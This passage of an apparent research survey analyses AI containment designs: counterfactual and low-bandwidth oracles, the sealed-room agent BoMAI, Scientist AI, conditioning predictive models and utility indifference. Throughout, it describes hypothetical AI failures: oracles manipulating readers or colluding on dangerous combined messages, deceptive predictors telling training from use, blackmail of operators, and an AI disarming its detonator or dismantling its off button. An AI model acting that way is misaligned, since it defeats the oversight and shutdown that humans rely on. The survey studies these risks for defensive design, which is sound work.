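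Within that limit, the oracle can give long answers. Operators can ask several questions at once and add up the scores, or ask for the most likely outcome and its probability. Suppose three companies have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being the most profitable. With g(o) = o², naming a company and giving its true chance earns an expected score of that chance squared. The expected scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely company.

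In *Contest*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either design. Several entrants suggested asking the counterfactual oracle to predict work that people would otherwise do themselves. One suggestion was to have it predict the most highly rated posts on a research forum over a future period, assuming nobody saw the prediction. If the prediction was erased, people would write the posts as usual and a program would measure how similar the prediction was to them. If the oracle predicted well, researchers could read the ideas in future posts before anyone had written them.

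One entrant suggested using the same approach to predict disasters, but pointed out that the oracle would have no reason to warn of a disaster severe enough to destroy the judge, because it would earn nothing in that future. Its forecasts could therefore make people feel safe when they were not.

### Incentive without ability

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to check arguments about which things a system would gain from influencing. A causal influence diagram has a node for each decision, reward and relevant fact, with arrows showing what affects what. In the diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because events determine whether the answer was correct.

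A system has an intervention incentive on a node if controlling that node would raise the highest expected reward the system could get. For systems that make a single decision, the paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a chain of arrows leads from the node to the reward, ignoring inputs that don't help with the decision. An ordinary oracle therefore has an incentive to influence the world, and its answer lets it do so.

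The counterfactual oracle never has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do so through its answer. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. When the judge scores the answer, nobody has read it, so the incentive remains but the answer can't affect the world.

This works only if the oracle has to answer before it can tell whether people will read the answer. If it knew they would, every answer would earn zero reward, and it would have no reason to prefer a true one.

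*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the design as a single diagram with two copies of the world. The answer affects one copy, where people read it, and the reward depends on the other, where nobody does. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model the system uses for planning. People could then read every real answer, but they would have no real unread answers with which to check whether the model was right about what happens without a forecast.

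If a diagram contains no chain of arrows from the world to the reward, the incentive is ruled out whatever the probabilities are. But this proof applies only to the diagram. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues warn that a diagram often only approximates reality, and that a system might find a way to affect its reward that its designers left out of the diagram. The analysis is best read as a list of the connections engineers have to cut, and it cannot show whether they have succeeded.

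### Whether anyone can build a tamper-proof judge

The safety argument fails without a reliable judge. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, suggested that the judge could be very simple. A computer would store the oracle's answer where it could affect nothing. Other people or instruments would record the outcome, and the computer would subtract one number from the other. Because the program only subtracts, it has no beliefs or sympathies that the oracle could manipulate.

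The researcher Alex Turner replied that the judge is still a physical machine, and that making it hard to tamper with is the same problem as building a secure box. Dai thought the risk was much smaller than if people scored the answers after reading them. That seems right for numerical forecasts but is less clear for the forum posts, where the judge has to compare pieces of writing. A program that does this is more complicated than one that subtracts numbers, and more likely to give high scores to answers that don't deserve them.

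Paul Christiano, another researcher, argued that ordinary training would not push a system towards tampering, so the real question was what goal the system would end up with. Dai then compared two systems that training might produce. One tries to make its answer close to the true outcome, and the other tries to make the judge report a small error. They behave identically when neither has an opportunity to tamper, so the developers cannot tell from training scores which one they have.

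Dai soon saw that even the system that wants its answer to be close to the outcome might be dangerous, since it could change the outcome to match its answer. Developers need a system that minimises its error while treating the outcome as something it can't influence, even if it can. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubted that training would reliably produce one.

The judge also depends on its source of information. If a hostile government or another AI is likely to control that source by the time the forecast is judged, the oracle does best by predicting what the controller will report. The controller could then reward answers that help it. Shorter-term forecasts reduce this danger because they leave less time for anyone to take control of the source.

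### Learning from rare erasures

The operators lose an answer with every erasure, so they will want few erasures, but the oracle learns only from erasures. If one question in a hundred ends in an erasure, 500 training examples require about 50,000 questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted their network's progress against the number of erasures, so their graph does not show how many questions the training would require.

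Dai's solution is to treat the oracle as an ordinary learning system that never stops training. Developers could first train it on past records, then use erasures to keep it up to date as the world changes. Because the erasures are random, any question could be used for training or have its answer read, so the training questions are of the same kind as the ones people rely on. Christiano had earlier proposed the same method for supervising AI systems.

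Commenters under *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* disagreed about how a learning system would be affected by scoring zero whenever people read its answers. One argued that if 99 answers in 100 score zero regardless of quality, the system may learn that accuracy hardly matters. Another suggested skipping the learning step whenever an answer is read, which removes the problem. The commenters also considered whether an untrained oracle, trying answers at random, might produce a message that got it released. The chance is negligible for all but very short answers, because almost all random text is gibberish.

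Rare erasures also make the design sensitive to small mistakes in the oracle's goals. Suppose training has left the oracle with a slight preference about what happens when people read its answers. If the operators erase one answer in a hundred, a manipulative answer lowers the oracle's accuracy score in one episode and satisfies that preference in the other 99. The oracle would manipulate if satisfying the preference were worth more to it than about a hundredth of the lost score. More frequent erasures would help, but even with half the answers erased, the oracle would still manipulate if the preference were worth more to it than the lost score.

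### When there is more than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid operators from asking again after an erasure, even though the operators still want an answer. If oracle A predicts that an erasure will lead people to consult oracle B, then A's best forecast becomes the value of F after people have read B's answer, instead of the undisturbed value of F.

One of the fictional companies has an undisturbed profit of 6. If A's forecast is erased and people read B's forecast, b, instead, the profit will be 4.2 + 0.6b, so that is what A forecasts. If B makes its forecast in the same way, and we ignore the rare case in which both are erased, the two forecasts can agree only at 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling forecast the design was meant to avoid.

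Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think operators would probably break the rule, perhaps without noticing, by rewording a question or splitting it into parts. The rule is also hard to enforce across organisations. In their example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast, but accounts for people reading the other's, so the two can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast even if both companies follow the rules.

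Operators could instead reward an oracle only when every relevant answer is erased. If each answer had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of erasure, this would happen once in 10,000 questions for two oracles and once in a million for three. Using the same random draw for every oracle would keep the rate at one in a hundred, but competing companies would have to agree to lose their answers at the same time.

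Rubi and Johannes also consider asking what would happen in a world where nobody could build an oracle. This would prevent the forecasts from influencing one another, but nobody knows how to train a system to make them, since no such world exists to check its answers against. The forecasts would also be of little use for some questions, such as how to regulate advanced AI, because that world would not have any.

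Two oracles, A and B, might also help each other. When A's answer is erased, people are probably still reading B's, so B's answer could change the world in ways that raise A's score, and A's could do the same for B. Both would score higher if they both gave manipulative answers. An oracle that considers only the effects of its own answer has no reason to take part, because the benefit goes to the other. The danger is greater if the oracles are copies of the same system, since each might expect the other to choose as it does.

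The discussion under *Contest* raised a stranger possibility. Suppose a hostile AI would arise next month if the oracle's answer were erased, and the oracle is predicting something further ahead. The hostile AI could arrange for the oracle to score well if its answer contained a message that would help bring about a similar AI sooner when people read it. A series of oracles with overlapping forecasts could pass such a message back over a much longer period. Dai pointed out that the hostile AI would have to give something up in its own world for the sake of another world it will never be in. Commenters suggested keeping forecasts short and, after each erasure, not using oracles until the forecast period had ended. Both measures are worth adopting anyway, because they also stop one oracle's answer from affecting another's.

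### How the low-bandwidth oracle works

The low-bandwidth oracle has to pick its answer from a list of answers that its designers believe are safe. The oracle might prefer an output that would get it released, but that output isn't on the list. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter messages.

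People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose L is a list of 26 companies and the oracle is asked which company's shares will do best next week. If r(o) is the final rank of the company it names, the oracle's reward could be (26 − r(o))/25. It would get 1 for naming the best performer, 0.8 for the sixth best and 0 for the worst.

Because people act on the oracle's answer, the oracle can make that answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcome does not depend on the answer, or questions that are "top answer preserving". To define the term, they add a blank answer to the list, which stands for saying nothing. A question is top answer preserving if the answer that would have scored best after a blank still scores best when the oracle gives it.

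For example, suppose shares in companies X, Y and Z would rise by 10%, 8% and 6% if the oracle said nothing. If naming a company adds one percentage point to its rise, Y would rise by only 9% if named, still behind X's 10%. The oracle does best by naming X, as it should. If naming a company adds five points, Y would rise by 13% if named and Z by 11%, so either could beat X's 10%. All three answers then earn the full reward, and the oracle's choice determines which company rises most.

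Operators can also ask questions whose answers are hard to score. To find out which of several research projects deserves money, they could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They can judge this entirely subjectively, without defining success in advance. However, people who know which project the oracle chose may favour it, so one contest entry hid the oracle's choice among several random ones.

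The counterfactual oracle could handle the same question if the operators promised to fund two random projects after an erasure and compare them. The judge could score the oracle only if one of the two was the project it had named, so with a long list the oracle would learn extremely slowly.

Another entry is a good example of the low-bandwidth design. Programmers give the oracle some source code, a list of every location in it, and a list of common types of error. The oracle picks one location and one type. Experts look there, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious an error they find. Its answer can't put an error into the code, and the experts can check it before anyone relies on it.

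### Why safe answers can be unsafe together

Suppose designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. Specifying one answer takes 10 bits (2^10 = 1,024), so they might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5.

Each of the two oracles picks its message from a list of 32, all of which the designers have checked. But readers see the two messages together, and nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible combinations. One of these could lead people to release the oracles, even if every message is safe on its own.

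Whether the oracles would send that combination depends on how the operators reward them. If someone can check the first half on its own, the operators can reward the first oracle and shut it down before running the second, so the first gains nothing from what the combined message does later. Often, though, half an answer makes no sense without the other half, so the operators have to reward both oracles at the end.

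In that case, suppose each oracle gets 0.9 if together they give the right answer, 1 if they give the dangerous combination, and 0 for any mixture of the two. Each oracle then does best to match what it expects from its partner. If it expects an honest half, answering honestly earns it 0.9 instead of 0, and if it expects the dangerous half, completing the combination earns it 1 instead of 0. The oracles can produce the dangerous combination without a secret channel if each expects the other to give its half. The risk is greater if they answer in turn and the second can see what the first has sent, because the first can send its half of the dangerous combination knowing that its partner will do best to finish it.

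The same problem arises if one oracle answers a series of questions and maximizes its total reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that can be split into small parts, so that people can check each answer before asking the next part. This works for finding errors in code, but not for a plan whose parts make sense only as a whole.

### Whether the list is really safe

Nobody knows how short a message can be and still be dangerous. There may be no single minimum length, because even one word can do great harm, as with the false "yes" about the dam. The designers therefore also have to consider what people will do after each answer.

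They can do this thoroughly for a list of 26 companies. It is harder for a list of courses of action, as in a contest entry that would let the oracle choose whichever had the best consequences. Even if every item is reasonable in itself, the oracle could do harm by steering people away from the one they need. A commenter gave the example of a hostile AI that is about to arise and would give the oracle the maximum reward. If one option on the list would stop that AI, the oracle has a reason to recommend another.

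The list also limits people to ideas they already have. The counterfactual oracle can write at length and could describe a research project nobody has thought of, but its answer has passed no safety check, so readers rely entirely on the oracle having had no reason to mislead them.

### Whether the oracle would care about only one episode

Both designs assume that an oracle cares only about its reward in the current episode. A counterfactual oracle that also cared about later episodes would have a reason to manipulate people whenever they read its answers, for example to gain control of the judge. A low-bandwidth oracle that cared about later episodes could spread a dangerous message across many answers that are each safe on their own.

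Shutting the oracle down after each answer does not make it indifferent to what comes next. A commenter under *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* pointed out that an almost identical system will probably face a similar question tomorrow, and today's oracle might want that system to succeed.

Whether training would produce such an oracle depends partly on the training method. In the discussion under Dai's post, the commenter Ofer imagined a method that leaves a system unchanged when it succeeds and replaces it with a random one when it fails. After a long time, the surviving systems would tend to be those that help themselves succeed in future episodes, even though the method looks at only one episode at a time. Christiano replied that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise the reward within each episode, at least roughly. Ofer later agreed that the argument did not seem to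 apply to those algorithms.

Evan Hubinger, another researcher in the discussion, was less reassured. Developers impose the boundaries between episodes, but in the real world actions before a boundary affect what happens after it. A system that learns to plan ahead within an episode might continue planning past its end, because a general habit of planning may be easier to learn than one that stops at an arbitrary moment. Dai thought that further training would remove the habit wherever it made the current answer worse. But it would not remove a concern for later episodes that doesn't worsen answers during training and affects the oracle's behavior only when it has a chance to act on that concern.

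## Sealed-room agents and predictors without goals

A system has no reason to leave its box, or to influence anyone outside it, if nothing outside affects what it is trying to achieve. Researchers have tried to bring this about either by sealing a reward-maximising agent in a room and settling its reward before anything can leave, or by training a system to predict events without preferring any of them.

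### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). "Myopic" means it maximises reward only within the current episode, as the low-bandwidth oracle is supposed to. "Unambitious" means it has no reason to seek power outside its room.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door and a human operator. At each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the reward for every remaining step is 0. If the operator leaves after step 40 of a 100-step episode, the agent loses up to 60 points. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it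 and the door locks again.

Even if the agent persuaded the operator to do it a favour in the outside world, the operator could do so only after leaving, when the agent's reward for the episode was already settled, so the agent would gain nothing from it. The operator is there because people can judge things that a program can't, such as whether a research plan is promising. Cohen and colleagues say that having a person in the room is not a safety measure.

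BoMAI learns partly by letting a second person, the mentor, choose the actions for whole episodes. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, there is only so much to learn, and the chance that it calls on the mentor falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually expects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would get. They speculate that it would do far better.

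### What the theorem proves

The rules of the room make outside influence useless to the agent, but the agent also has to learn this. BoMAI plans with a world-model, a program that predicts the observation and reward that will follow each action. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the model that is most probable given its experience.

Two models could fit that experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator types. In the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever altered the memory, the two numbers have always matched. An agent that planned with the memory model might try to get the operator to do something after leaving the room that would change the stored number.

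Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models for the memory they use while predicting an episode, but not for memory used between episodes. A model in which only the room affects the reward can stop simulating the rest of the world during the episode and update it afterwards. A model in which the reward depends on what the operator does after leaving has to compute that before the episode ends, which should take more memory. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

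A model is benign if an episode's rewards, as the model represents them, do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. The main theorem is:

lim_{β→0} P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1

In other words, designers can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. The proof combines three claims:

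1. After enough episodes, the most probable model predicts almost perfectly what follows from the actions the agent actually takes.
2. With a severe enough penalty, the most probable model very probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate one needs.
3. Any model that is accurate but not benign uses more memory than that.

A model that is not benign must therefore be either inaccurate or too large, so BoMAI eventually stops planning with such models. The first two claims follow from Hutter's earlier results on Bayesian prediction, but the third is an assumption.

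### Whether the assumptions hold

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives some preliminary evidence for the third claim. For each of ten standard test environments for learning agents, Cohen and his colleagues found the smallest neural network that scored above the median. These networks were 8 to 24 units wide for the three simplest environments, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for the two most complicated. The evidence is weak because people had picked the network sizes for various reasons, and because the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room, which nobody tested.

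The proof also assumes that a true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers. BoMAI would have to consider every computable world to guarantee this, so nobody can run it. Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, the idealised method of searching a game to the end, which preceded programs that play chess well. But a practical approximation would need its own safety argument, because this proof relies on exact calculations. The theorem also assumes that the room is sealed and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

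A more serious limitation is that the guarantee is only asymptotic. The theorem gives no number of episodes after which the agent is safe. A harsher memory penalty, meaning a smaller β, could also lengthen the wait. Cohen and colleagues' bound on how much BoMAI relies on its mentor is inversely proportional to the true model's initial weight. If the true model needs 100 more cells than the simplest one, halving β divides its weight relative to the simplest by 2^100, or about 10^30. Lowering β therefore strengthens the eventual guarantee but weakens the guarantee about how soon the agent learns.

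The argument for the early period is only informal. The agent should quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, which the mentor can demonstrate, and should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, but a system built on a large language model would start with detailed knowledge of the outside world and have to learn about the door afterwards.

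### What the operator takes out of the room

Even an unambitious BoMAI has an incentive to influence the operator during the episode. It earns reward for solutions that the operator finds convincing, and correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognise it. The counterfactual oracle avoids this incentive because its reward is already fixed whenever someone reads its answer.

Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this kind of deception by trial and error. If a solution turns out to be wrong, the operators return knowing more, hear a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument that it will fail. This works when failures do little harm and are easy to see. If a town had already built an unsound dam on the agent's advice, the correction would come too late, even though the agent had no interest in flooding the town.

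They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward, and because it is indifferent to the outside world, it would have no reason to call the damage off. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This is a good reply as long as the operator recognises the threat and is willing to discard that episode's work.

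The 2021 paper suggests two variants meant to produce correct answers, not just convincing ones. In one, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. A false argument should be harder to sustain against an opponent who gains by exposing it.

The other variant scores the agent on how well the operator forecasts events after talking to it. If the operator gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is ln 0.8, or about −0.22, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 50%. The agent predicts events as if its actions could not affect them, so it has no reason to rig them. This variant still needs the room because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the agent would otherwise have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

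### The dispute over tool AI

BoMAI has a goal, and the room limits what that goal gives it reason to do. In 2012, Karnofsky proposed a tool, modelled on Google Maps, that would have no aims concerning its users. He made the proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, and argued that most software already works this way and that a very capable AI could too.

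Yudkowsky replied the same year that a map program is easy to trust because its users care about little besides travel time and can see the whole route. A plan for ending a disease would have more consequences than anyone could read, so the tool would have to choose which ones to show. To choose well, it would need a good model of what people care about, and supplying one is among the hardest parts of making an agent safe. The plan that scored highest on a simple measure might have a terrible side effect that the tool's summary left out.

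This is a convincing answer to the claim that tools are automatically safe. But it doesn't show that a tool would have any reason to hide the side effect, so people could still find it by asking more questions. That is a much better position than facing an agent that benefits from their ignorance.

In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents even if the tools were safe. Agents don't have to wait for approval, so competing developers would prefer them. He also expected agents to be more intelligent, because choosing actions helps with learning and reasoning. For example, a chemistry agent can choose its next experiment to learn as much as possible, while a tool analyses whatever results people give it.

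The commercial part of this prediction has held up well. LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation in Montreal, says the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on agents that plan and act across almost every task people can perform. The argument about intelligence is a weaker objection to tools than it appears, because a system can choose which calculation to do next without having any goal about the outside world. Choosing experiments is harder to separate from acting, though people could review proposed experiments before running any.

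### Scientist AI

The most developed recent plan for a predictor without goals is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

The proposal combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with a question-answering component, which uses those theories to estimate probabilities instead of relying only on the best one. Suppose a patient's symptoms make influenza 70% likely and malaria 30% likely, and a drug helps 10% of people with influenza and 90% of people with malaria. The chance that it helps this patient is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%. Using only the more likely theory, influenza, would give 10%.

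LawZero breaks agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world), each of which is a matter of degree. Boxing a system reduces only its affordances. LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have few affordances and little goal-directedness.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* traces unwanted goals largely to training by reward. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that happened to earn it. The paper also compares a reward-trained AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish, then grows up and finds that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands.

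Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026 how training could avoid such goals. They also want to avoid a problem with ordinary language models, which may pick up human drives such as self-preservation as they learn to imitate human writing. They propose contextualisation, which means rewriting the training data to separate facts from claims. If a company's website states that a drug is safe, the data records that the website made this claim, and the system estimates separately whether the drug is safe. People can then ask about the drug itself rather than what somebody would write about it. The paper lists what this rewriting has to achieve but does not provide a finished method.

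A further requirement, consequence invariance, is that training never favours one predictor over another because of what happens when people use its predictions. The system learns from fixed data. It may predict the effects of its own answers, but training does not reward it for bringing any of them about.

An example adapted from the paper shows why rewarding accuracy isn't enough. A counter moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could steer the counter to +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter was below +5 and 25% whenever it was above.

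A fully consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If it forecasts 75% at −3, it must forecast 25% at +3. It therefore can't steer to +5, which would require a forecast of 75% at both positions. It can still steer to 0, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not protect against symmetrical targets. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will inevitably make asymmetrical errors.

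### What the 2026 safety argument proves

Scientist AI would answer through a guardrail, ordinary code that withholds a prediction if releasing it seems too likely to cause a harm that people have specified in advance. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if it would add more than an accepted amount of risk even behind the guardrail. Their main theorem is:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

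R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error, when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. After training, the dangerous share at each level of error is therefore at most C × R, so the overall share is too. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

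Nobody knows how large C and R are. R might be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. To harm 100 users badly, it might have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each. If each of those 10,000 errors independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance that all of them would happen is 10^−20,000.

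This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example is reassuring almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. A network that had learned one mistaken rule, such as that advice to avoid friends is harmless, could make thousands of those errors together. Such networks might be uncommon, but not nearly as rare as one in 10^20,000.

A small C is also hard to establish. Training selects predictors that would almost never turn up at random. Consequence invariance removes any direct reward for dangerous ones, but training might still favour them if, for example, goal-directed networks were easier to find than others with the same error. Bengio and colleagues assume that this effect is limited and suggest testing the assumption by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would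 refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

A simpler result does not depend on C being small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal one, so if the ideal predictor is safe behind the guardrail, the trained one eventually will be too. Like the theorem about BoMAI, this result does not establish when that will happen. Neither result covers misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or interactions between several predictors.

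LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the work in July as a formal safety case. That headline overstates the result, which is a bound made of two unmeasured quantities. Be Giant reports that, as of November 2026, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI would first watch other companies' AI systems and block actions that seemed too risky. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which seems sensible whatever the values of C and R.

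### Asking a predictor about unlikely worlds

Language models are first trained to predict text, so people might get useful work from them by carefully choosing what to have them predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) analyses this approach. Conditioning a model means giving it something to treat as true and having it predict what is likely given that. For example, a researcher could give the model the title page of a report that solves an important problem and have it predict the rest.

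Even a predictor with no goals could then produce a dangerous text, because the most likely author of the report might be a hostile AI. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% probability to a hostile superintelligent AI already existing, and such an AI would certainly publish a fake solution. If there is no such AI, human researchers have a 10% chance of publishing a real solution. Given that a report exists, the probability that the AI wrote it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%.

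If the problem is harder and people have only a 0.1% chance of solving it, the same calculation gives a probability of about 91% that the AI is the author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the general point that asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which increases this risk.

The approach can still be worthwhile. With the easier problem, the researcher has a 91% chance of getting a genuine solution, compared with about 10% from waiting for people to publish one. The paper notes that this advantage depends on hostile AI being unlikely to begin with. If the predictor assigned a 60% probability to a hostile AI existing, about 94% of the predicted reports would be fakes.

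LawZero's design partly addresses this by separating a generator, which proposes ideas, from a neutral estimator, which evaluates them. A fake solution would have to get past the estimator, so the amount of protection depends on whether the estimator can detect a harmful plan that a more capable system wrote to look harmless.

### Whether goals could arise in training anyway

*Conditioning Predictive Models* lists a separate danger, that the predictor is actually a deceptive agent. To predict people well, a network has to represent how they plan, and it might start using similar planning to choose its own answers. If it answered accurately throughout training so that it could pursue some other goal later, its training scores would look just like an honest predictor's.

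Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to get many safety questions wrong in a coordinated way to do serious harm, and that training penalises wrong answers. They also want the system to calculate its answers using intermediate claims that it states for people to inspect. A hidden plan would then have to appear among the claims or make the probabilities inconsistent. They concede that a network might hold knowledge that it cannot express in words, which this check would miss.

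The reply about wrong answers works only if the errors show up during training. Researchers at LawZero have found some evidence that a network might be able to tell training from use. They disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and asked the models which sentence was affected. All the models could easily learn to identify it, often with perfect accuracy. One type of disturbance imitated dropout, a technique that developers have used in training, and the researchers discuss whether dropout could signal to a model that it is being trained. Detecting such a signal falls far short of exploiting it, but the safety theorem treats a predictor as a fixed rule for turning questions into answers, so it doesn't seem to cover a network that answers differently once training is over.

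### Turning a predictor into an agent

A predictor without goals can still become part of a system that has them. Suppose a manager writes a short program that lists 1,000 possible actions every morning, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to meet a sales target, and carries out the one with the highest chance. The program and the predictor together maximise expected utility, just as the chess robot does. If misleading the company's auditors would make the target easier to hit, the program will do so.

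Bengio and colleagues accept that people can use their predictor in this way, and they leave the safety of such agents to future work. One advantage of their design is that the goal is written in code people can read and change, whereas an ordinary agent's goal may be hard to find in its neural network. The guardrail can also check each action before the program carries it out.

But checking actions one at a time may not be enough. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that a harm happens to the chance that it doesn't. If it permits any action that raises the log-odds by less than 0.05, and the effects add up, a hundred permitted actions could raise the log-odds by nearly 5, enough to take a 0.01% chance of harm to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest an overall risk budget. These safeguards help only people who want to be careful,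 since anyone with direct access to the predictor could write the same program without a guardrail.

Repeated queries can also undo contextualisation. A user could rebuild an ordinary language model from Scientist AI by asking how likely a document is to continue with each possible next word. Bengio and colleagues mention this as an advantage, because it suggests their design would keep all of a language model's abilities. But the rebuilt model would again imitate human writing, including whatever goals and deceptions that writing expresses.

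## Utility indifference, or making a system not care about an event

Utility indifference removes only an agent's reason to make one chosen event more or less likely. Unlike boxing an agent or building a predictor without goals, it leaves the agent free to pursue its goals in the wider world.

### An AI guarded by explosives

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose makers are unsure what it wants. They hope it will cooperate but want to be able to destroy it if it turns against them, so someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator. An AI that knows this has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before doing anything suspicious. Armstrong thinks this would be only a slight extra difficulty for an extremely intelligent system.

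Suppose the AI can either defect at once or disarm the charge first. If it defects at once, the observer presses the button and the charge has a 99% chance of going off. The AI gets a utility of 10 if the charge fails and 0 if it fires, so this plan has an expected utility of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Disarming the charge first takes effort and might go wrong, so that plan has an expected utility of 9, which is still higher, and the AI chooses it.

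If the AI also got 10 when the charge destroyed it, it would have no reason to disarm the charge. But its makers may not be able to find out what a successful defection is worth to the AI, because its utility function may be too complicated to understand. They may not even be able to define defection. If they could do both, they would do better to give defection a very low utility. Armstrong's method doesn't require them to know the value of defection or to define it.

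### How the adjustment works

Let X be a random event that the AI cannot influence, such as a quantum measurement inside the detonator. The measurement happens when the observer presses the button. With probability p the result is X = 1 and the charge fires. Otherwise X = 0 and it does not. The makers then adjust the AI's utility function, u, as follows:

1. Take every possible world in which the measurement happens, and group together those with the same history up to that moment. Call one such group E.
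2. Split E into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0.
3. Work out U(E₁) and U(E₀), the expected utility of being in each set.
4. In E₁, replace u by u − U(E₁) + U(E₀). Leave u unchanged in E₀ and in every world where the measurement never happens.

Subtracting U(E₁) brings the average utility in E₁ to zero, and adding U(E₀) then raises it to U(E₀). The expected utility of the whole group is therefore pU(E₀) + (1 − p)U(E₀) = U(E₀), whatever p is. All the worlds in a group have the same history before the measurement, so any evidence the AI gets before then rules out either the whole group or none of it. The AI's choice of plan therefore never depends on p.

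In the example, the worlds where the AI defects at once have U(E₁) = 0 and U(E₀) = 10. A world where the charge fires is now worth 0 − 0 + 10 = 10, so defecting at once is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10, more than the 9 from disarming the charge first. The AI therefore leaves the charge alone, and if it defects, the charge has a 99% chance of destroying it.

The difference between the plans can be much smaller than this. Armstrong's blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* describes an AI with a 1% chance of failing for unrelated reasons if it ignores the observer, and a 2% chance if it also tries to control the observer. Once the AI is indifferent to the explosion, the extra 1% risk is enough to make it leave the observer alone.

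However, indifference only keeps the AI from disarming the charge if doing so would hinder its other goals. If disarming the charge had no effect on those goals, the AI would have no preference either way, and if it helped them, the AI would do it. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) gives the example of an AI that dismantles its off button because it needs the raw materials. He concludes that people have to combine indifference with more active measures.

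### Why the worlds have to share a history

Armstrong first thought of using one average for all the worlds where X = 1 and another for those where X = 0. Bostrom found a flaw in this, which the blog post illustrates with four equally likely worlds. Worlds A and A′ share a history up to X, as do B and B′.

| World | X | Original utility | Adjusted with one overall average | Adjusted within each group |
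|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A′ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
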